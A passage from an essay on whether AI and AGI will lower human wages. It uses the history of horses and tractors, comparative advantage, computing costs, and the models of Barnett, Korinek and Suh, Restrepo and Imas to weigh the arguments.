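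The internal combustion engine eventually replaced horses in nearly all their jobs, but this took decades. The first gasoline tractors were huge and could plow but not work among growing crops. The Farmall of 1924 could work among crops, and from 1932 rubber tires made tractors useful for hauling as well. Even in 1940, more than half of American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, while only 5 percent had tractors and no draft animals.

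Horses lasted so long partly because a farmer who needed a team for a few weeks of cultivating had to feed it all year, so using it for other work cost little extra. A few tasks that tractors did badly could therefore keep horses employed in many others. Once tractors could do those tasks too, farmers no longer had this reason to keep a team.

### Moving to new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2015), in *The Race Between Man and Machine*, reply to Leontief in a footnote that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new, more complex tasks. They show that from 1980 to 2007 employment grew faster in occupations with more new kinds of work. About 70 percent of the tasks of software developers in 2000, for example, had not appeared in an index of occupations ten years earlier. Total employment grew by 17.1 percent over the period, and the extra growth in occupations with new tasks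 accounts for about half of that.

In their model, automation also tends to correct itself. When machines take over old tasks, labor becomes cheaper relative to capital, so firms gain more from inventing new tasks for people and less from automating further. The one exception they note is that labor's share of income can settle at a lower level if automation becomes permanently easier to invent.

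The contrast with horses is less clear than the footnote suggests, because horses also got new work, hauling goods to and from railway stations. They did it for decades, until engines could do it too. If machines can learn a new task as soon as someone invents it, a firm has no reason to give the task to people unless they cost less than the machines. People may still have a comparative advantage in the task, as horses did in plowing, but that does not guarantee them a wage they can live on.

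### Owning, voting and buying

Brynjolfsson and McAfee give several other reasons why people are not like horses. One is that robots could not yet clear a table as well as a busboy. Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected people to keep such advantages for at least ten years. This reason no longer holds once machines can learn every task. Their other reasons do not depend on what machines can do.

Unlike horses, people can own capital and vote for taxes, transfers or limits on machines. Leontief had made both points in 1966, when he remarked that horses with stocks and bonds would have prospered long after losing their jobs. If machines did all the work, capital would provide nearly all income. But ownership is very unequal. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite an estimate that the richest 1 percent held 48 percent of the world's wealth in 2014, and Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population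 rarely owns much more than 5 percent. They suggest wider ownership on the model of Alaska's oil fund, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 that year. Such a dividend replaces lost wages without giving anyone a job. Voters could protect jobs directly by restricting machines, but people would then be employed because of the law rather than comparative advantage.

Unlike horses, people are also customers, and Simon had relied on their wanting more than the economy could produce. Brynjolfsson and McAfee explain why this is not enough to support wages. Demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century but did almost nothing for horses, because other things could supply it. Spending supports wages only if buyers want something that takes human work. They think buyers often do, since part of what people pay for in a teacher, a therapist or a favorite bartender is the company of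 another person. Horses still have work of this kind in racing and pony rides, where only a horse will do. This reason for employing people would hold even if machines could learn everything, provided customers still preferred a person when a machine did the job as well.

### Tabarrok on imperfect substitutes

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses, meaning engines were better by about the same ratio at every task. He argues that AI, by contrast, is much further ahead of people in some tasks than in others, so people can specialize and will produce more as AI spreads. He admits that this does not guarantee higher wages, because the price of the goods people make could fall faster than their output rises.

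The history of the tractor does not support his account of the horses. Tractors could plow long before they could cultivate row crops, so their advantage over horses varied widely by task. It also varies in Tim H's example, where the tractor is five times as good as the horse at plowing and ten times as good at haulage. The two are imperfect substitutes, but the farmer still gets rid of the horse when the tractor becomes cheap enough.

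Tabarrok's better argument is that people can use new technology and capital, whereas a horse cannot drive a tractor. In the comments on his own essay, Tim H set out a small model that shows how much this could help:

output = A·L^s·K^(1−s) + B·M

Here L is labor, K is the capital people work with, and M is the capital in machines that work alone. A and B measure how productive the two methods are, and *s* is labor's share of what the first method produces, usually about two-thirds. Investors move capital between the methods until it earns the same return in both. When B rises, they put more into the machines that work alone, and people have less capital to work with. The wage is proportional to

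A·(A/B)^((1−s)/s)

With *s* at two-thirds, the wage stays constant if A grows one-third as fast as B. If the machines that work alone improve by 10 percent a year, the technology that people use must improve by about 3.3 percent a year to keep wages from falling. In Tim H's pessimistic case, it improves by only 1 or 2 percent. The model has a single good, so it leaves out specialization and preferences for human service, and it probably understates future wages. But it shows that people's ability to use technology is not enough by itself to maintain wages.

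Tabarrok also expects people to move up to managing AI workers. But machines that can learn every task could learn that one too. He acknowledges that his argument would be in doubt if AI stopped getting more intelligent while robots improved greatly, since machines would then come closer to being perfect substitutes for people.

### Albrecht on where the money goes

Albrecht looks at spending instead of tasks, and argues that demand for human labor would fall to zero only if no spending paid for human work at any stage of production. When AI makes one thing cheaper, people spend the savings on something else, and so far much of that money has gone to services, which use a lot of labor. He cites research that attributes over 75 percent of the long-term shift between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to price changes. In an experiment he describes, making a work of art exclusive raised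 its value by 44 percent if a human had made it and by 21 percent if AI had.

Albrecht then supposes that AI automates 85 percent of the economy and that human labor accounts for at least 30 percent of the value of the rest. Labor would still receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percent, of all spending. He calls this the lowest possible bound, but it holds only if both assumptions do. If machines can learn the remaining work, the assumptions hold only as long as buyers insist on human workers or the law requires them. Albrecht concedes that if AI becomes a perfect substitute for human labor, firms will use AI for everything if it is even slightly cheaper.

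Workers can also be harmed without demand for their labor falling to zero. The United States still had about 3 million horses in 1960, even though the tractor had made them worse off as workers. Albrecht notes that growth can make up for labor's smaller share of income. But if that share fell from about 60 percent today to 4.5 percent, income per worker would have to grow more than thirteenfold to keep average pay unchanged.

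## The debate over AGI and wages since 2024

The case Simon imagined is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can replace human labor in every task, including physical work. Noah Smith (2024) restated the comparative advantage argument for this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but still thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs.

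In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor would produce $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 by running an AI electrical engineer, so using it for the appointment gives up $1,000. The appointment therefore goes to the human doctor, even though the AI doctor would produce five times as much value.

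The example works because there is not enough computing power for both jobs. Smith's argument requires something that limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Computing power meets this condition because human brains and muscles do not use any. Many readers thought he was promising good jobs whatever happened. When he reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, he added a preface stressing that he had called this outcome possible and that it depends on such a limit.

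Smith also gives an exception for resources that both data centers and people need, such as energy and land. If the owners of AI can turn more energy into more AI, they may bid up the price of energy until other people cannot afford fuel or even food. Smith points out that agribusiness already takes most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leaves households short. He expects governments to prevent the worst, and in his preface he recommends some legal limit on data centers, which would itself create the scarcity his argument depends on.

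### What comparative advantage implies for pay

Simon's speed ratios imply upper and lower limits on the wage, although he did not calculate them himself. His computer is 1,000 times as fast as a person at arithmetic and 100 times as fast at dictation. If the machine rental (the price of using the computer for an hour) is *q*, no firm will pay a person more than *q*/100 for an hour of dictation, because a computer can do the same work for that price. The wage also cannot stay below *q*/1,000, because people would then be cheaper than computers even at arithmetic, and firms would compete to hire them.

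The wage lies between $2 and $20 if a computer hour costs $2,000, and between 10 cents and $1 if it costs $100. People have the same comparative advantage in dictation in both cases, but the wage range is 95 percent lower in the second.

The same reasoning applies to Smith's example of a doctor. Smith imagines a society so rich that people readily pay $2,000 for an appointment. If one appointment with the AI is worth five with a human doctor, a patient will pay the human doctor $2,000 only if the AI charges at least $10,000.

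A low wage in dollars need not mean poverty, because cheap computers also make other things cheap. At the upper limit, an hour's pay buys ten units of arithmetic, whatever *q* is. Smith's exception matters so much because workers lose when they buy things that do not get cheaper along with computing, such as land and the food grown on it.

These limits also assume that hiring a person costs nothing beyond the wage. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell in 2026, suggested that firms will organize production around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people. Including people would then cause delays and errors that could cancel their comparative advantage. In Simon's example, an hour of a stenographer's work saves only thirty-six seconds of computer time, so the hour is worth nothing if a computer needs thirty-six seconds to brief the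 stenographer and check the result.

### Will computing power stay expensive?

Smith and his critics therefore disagree largely about what happens to *q*. One reader objected that AI would become exponentially cheaper, as microchips and solar panels had. Smith replied that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more AI, so the opportunity cost of using AI keeps rising however much of it there is.

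This does not follow, because the wage depends on the price of an hour of computing, which can fall while total spending on computing rises. If firms can build more machines at a constant cost, they will keep building until the rental just covers that cost. Smith's second reply is that the cost may not stay constant. He cites Rock's law, under which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But computing became far cheaper even as factories became more expensive, because each new factory produced so much more of it.

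The history of computing mostly supports the critics. In the interview with Patel, Trammell described Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, as a rule that the value of computation halves every 18 months. Patel also cited economist Chad Jones's finding that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, even though the number of transistors has grown enormously. Recent prices, however, support Smith. According to Patel, renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more in 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out. He attributes the increase to smarter models, which make each hour of computing more valuable. The higher price may also mean that chipmakers have not yet caught up with demand.

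AI data centers can outbid consumers for resources that both use, such as memory chips. The market research firm IDC reported in *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) that demand from AI data centers had outrun supply and pushed up prices. Popal (2026), an IDC analyst, wrote that phone buyers were paying directly for the scarce memory and that the era of cheap smartphones was over. Smaller makers of cheap Android phones are the hardest hit, and Popal expects some to fail. Unlike land, however, memory can be manufactured, and Popal expects the supply to stabilize in 2028.

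### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research organization Epoch AI, makes the most direct case against relying on comparative advantage. He starts with a standard formula for output:

Y = A·L^a·K^b

Here L is labor, K is capital, A is the level of technology, and *a* and *b* are positive numbers that add up to 1 or less. In a competitive market, the wage equals the marginal product of labor, the extra output from one more unit of labor:

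wage = a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b

AGI that can replace workers counts as additional labor. Because *a* is less than 1, more labor lowers the wage unless capital grows or technology improves enough to offset it. If *a* is 0.6 (an invented figure), ten times as much labor with the same capital cuts the wage by 60 percent. Barnett thinks AGI could grow faster than other capital for a while, since the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge task.

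AGI could also help build railroads and factories. If capital grows as fast as labor and *a* and *b* add up to 1, the wage does not change. But production also needs land and energy, which Barnett assumes investment cannot increase. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. Multiplying labor and capital by ten while land stays fixed then lowers the wage by about 21 percent. A 26 percent improvement in technology would cancel the fall. Barnett thinks technological progress could plausibly keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

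Before the Industrial Revolution, wages tended toward the subsistence wage, the lowest on which a person can stay alive. If wages fell below it, people died, labor became scarcer and wages recovered. AGI removes this floor because owners will keep adding machines as long as each one earns its upkeep, which is mainly energy and may cost less than feeding a person. Barnett points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in some task even if wages fell below subsistence.

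Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. He is not predicting that people will starve, since they could live on investments, government payments or charity, and he is broadly optimistic about human welfare.

He guessed the odds rather than deriving them from the formula. His argument from physical limits implies no date, and a century of 1 percent growth multiplies productivity by only 2.7. Odds of 2 in 3 by 2125 therefore depend on assuming that AI will use up most possible improvements, or crowd the available land and energy, by then. His short-run mechanism is a shortage of capital, much like the exception Simon allowed, and saving could end it.

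Barnett himself discusses the main replies to his argument. AGI may speed up invention and help people accumulate capital, laws may protect human jobs, and customers may prefer human service. If he is right about the long run, the first two would only postpone the fall in wages. A preference for human service could have a lasting effect, because AI would then not fully substitute for people.

### Wages before and after full automation

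Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modeled how wages change as machines take over more tasks. Output in their model requires many small tasks that substitute poorly for one another. People can do all of them. Machines can do only the simpler ones, at which they are exactly as productive as people. Automation at first raises wages, because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot do. Labor stays scarce until the automated share of tasks reaches

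(K/L) / (1 + K/L)

where K/L is capital per worker. With one unit of capital per worker, the threshold is half of all tasks. With ten, it is about 91 percent. Beyond the threshold, too few tasks remain to occupy everyone, so some people work at automated tasks, where they can earn no more than the machines beside them. In one example with ten units of capital per worker, wages climb until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks and soon afterward drop by about 85 percent.

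Smith cites this model and says that wages collapse only when machines take over the last task. That is true if capital grows fast enough, but with limited capital, as in the example, wages collapse earlier.

Saving raises the threshold, so until automation is complete, wages depend on how fast capital grows relative to automation. If enough very difficult tasks always remain, wages can rise forever. In one simulation, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they recover once capital catches up. If machines can do every task, no amount of saving prevents the collapse. When Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years or within five, output grows about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario, but wages collapse. They also find that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

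In that model, machines have the same lead over people at every automated task. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, allows the lead to vary, as Simon did. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which need not expand for the economy to grow. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and hospitality is probably supplementary. As computing power grows, AI comes to do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it.

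Restrepo explains that AI has to help with every bottleneck task. This seems to contradict Ricardo, since one might expect people and AI to specialize in different tasks. But if people kept a bottleneck task to themselves, its output would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and it would hold back the whole economy. People still choose the work in which they save the most computing power, and they earn the price of what they save. In Simon's example, people and computers would both take dictation, and the wage would be exactly q/100. People in supplementary work that AI has left to them earn less than it would cost to replace them.

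Restrepo also proves that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced as people used to, they would produce the equivalent of their old wages, and the rest of the economy would lose the value of their current work. If current wages were below the old ones, the move would increase total output, so it would already have happened in a competitive economy. Labor's share of income would still approach zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second. Ten billion brains would perform up to 10^28, while computers might eventually reach 10^54.

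The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land and energy, the people in the zone have to compete with AGI for them and may end up worse off. These different assumptions explain how Barnett can expect wages to fall below subsistence while Restrepo expects them to hold up. Restrepo answers that AGI would help increase the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents together would rise in any case. A worker who owns no land would gain nothing from the rents.

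Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no automation, so his result does not show that workers would gain from here on. They also doubt that computing power will grow as he assumes. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. They cite the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that some abilities need enormous amounts of computing. At the time, the best AI had scored 16 percent on it and the average person 62 percent, but later systems have scored far higher.

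Slow growth in computing power would help workers by keeping *q* high. In Restrepo's model, total wages then rise throughout the transition, and people have time to change tasks. If computing power is plentiful and only the lack of new algorithms limits AI, a group's pay drops suddenly when AI can do the last task that only that group could do.

### Checking and coordinating

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, against Restrepo, that people will be missed. On this view, the bottleneck is the cost of having people verify what AI does, so their comparative advantage moves to directing AI, checking its work and accepting liability for it. But AI that can do every task can also check work, though it can't necessarily accept liability, because the law decides who can bear it.

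In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) study coordination, the ability to make a group work well together. Their example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at both coding and writing but help teams work together. A firm can run any number of copies of an AI for 1 unit each. A person who does not take a job gets 0.25.

| | Coder's or writer's pay | Coordinator's pay |
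|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI about as capable as the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI better than everyone at coding and writing | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In the last case, coordinators earn more than coders and writers because they make teams of AIs more productive. But they earn 80 percent less than they did without AI, and the coders and writers earn about 90 percent less. If AI also becomes better than people at coordinating, the coordinators lose their jobs, while the coders and writers stay employed through comparative advantage, at least when AI has only just reached this level.

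In the model by Imas and colleagues, the twelve coders and writers stay employed because a person without a job gets only 0.25 units. If that rises to 1 unit, all twelve stop working as AI improves, either gradually or all at once, depending on whether AI gets better at tasks or at coordination. They may still have a comparative advantage in something, but it no longer pays enough for them to take a job.

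### Human service

The upper limit on wages disappears if customers insist on a human worker, because no amount of computer time can then replace one. Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), calls this part of the economy the relational sector and includes teachers, nurses, therapists and hospitality workers. Like Albrecht, he expects people to spend more on it as AI makes them richer. He notes that Starbucks tried to run its cafes with more automation and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas. He accepts that labor's share of income may fall but does not expect it to reach zero.

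Restrepo doubts that the preference for people is so strong. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. This argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for sports. Thompson and colleagues point out that human effort is much of what sports spectators pay for.

Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, agrees in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that some goods are "human-intrinsic". A concert, for example, employs human performers by definition. But in a comment on Imas's essay he points out that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers, presumably because inventors have kept giving them other things to buy. He told Patel that a Mongolian economist of the distant past might have expected people who had enough yogurt, yurts and horses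 to spend the rest of their money on singers. Trammell also argues that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save the most and eventually own most of the wealth, so their tastes will largely determine what the economy produces.

Imas thinks performers are the wrong comparison. Patients would happily leave most of a doctor's tasks to a machine, but they may still pay extra to hear the diagnosis from a person. How many jobs are like this depends on how much extra people would pay, and Imas says nobody has collected that data.
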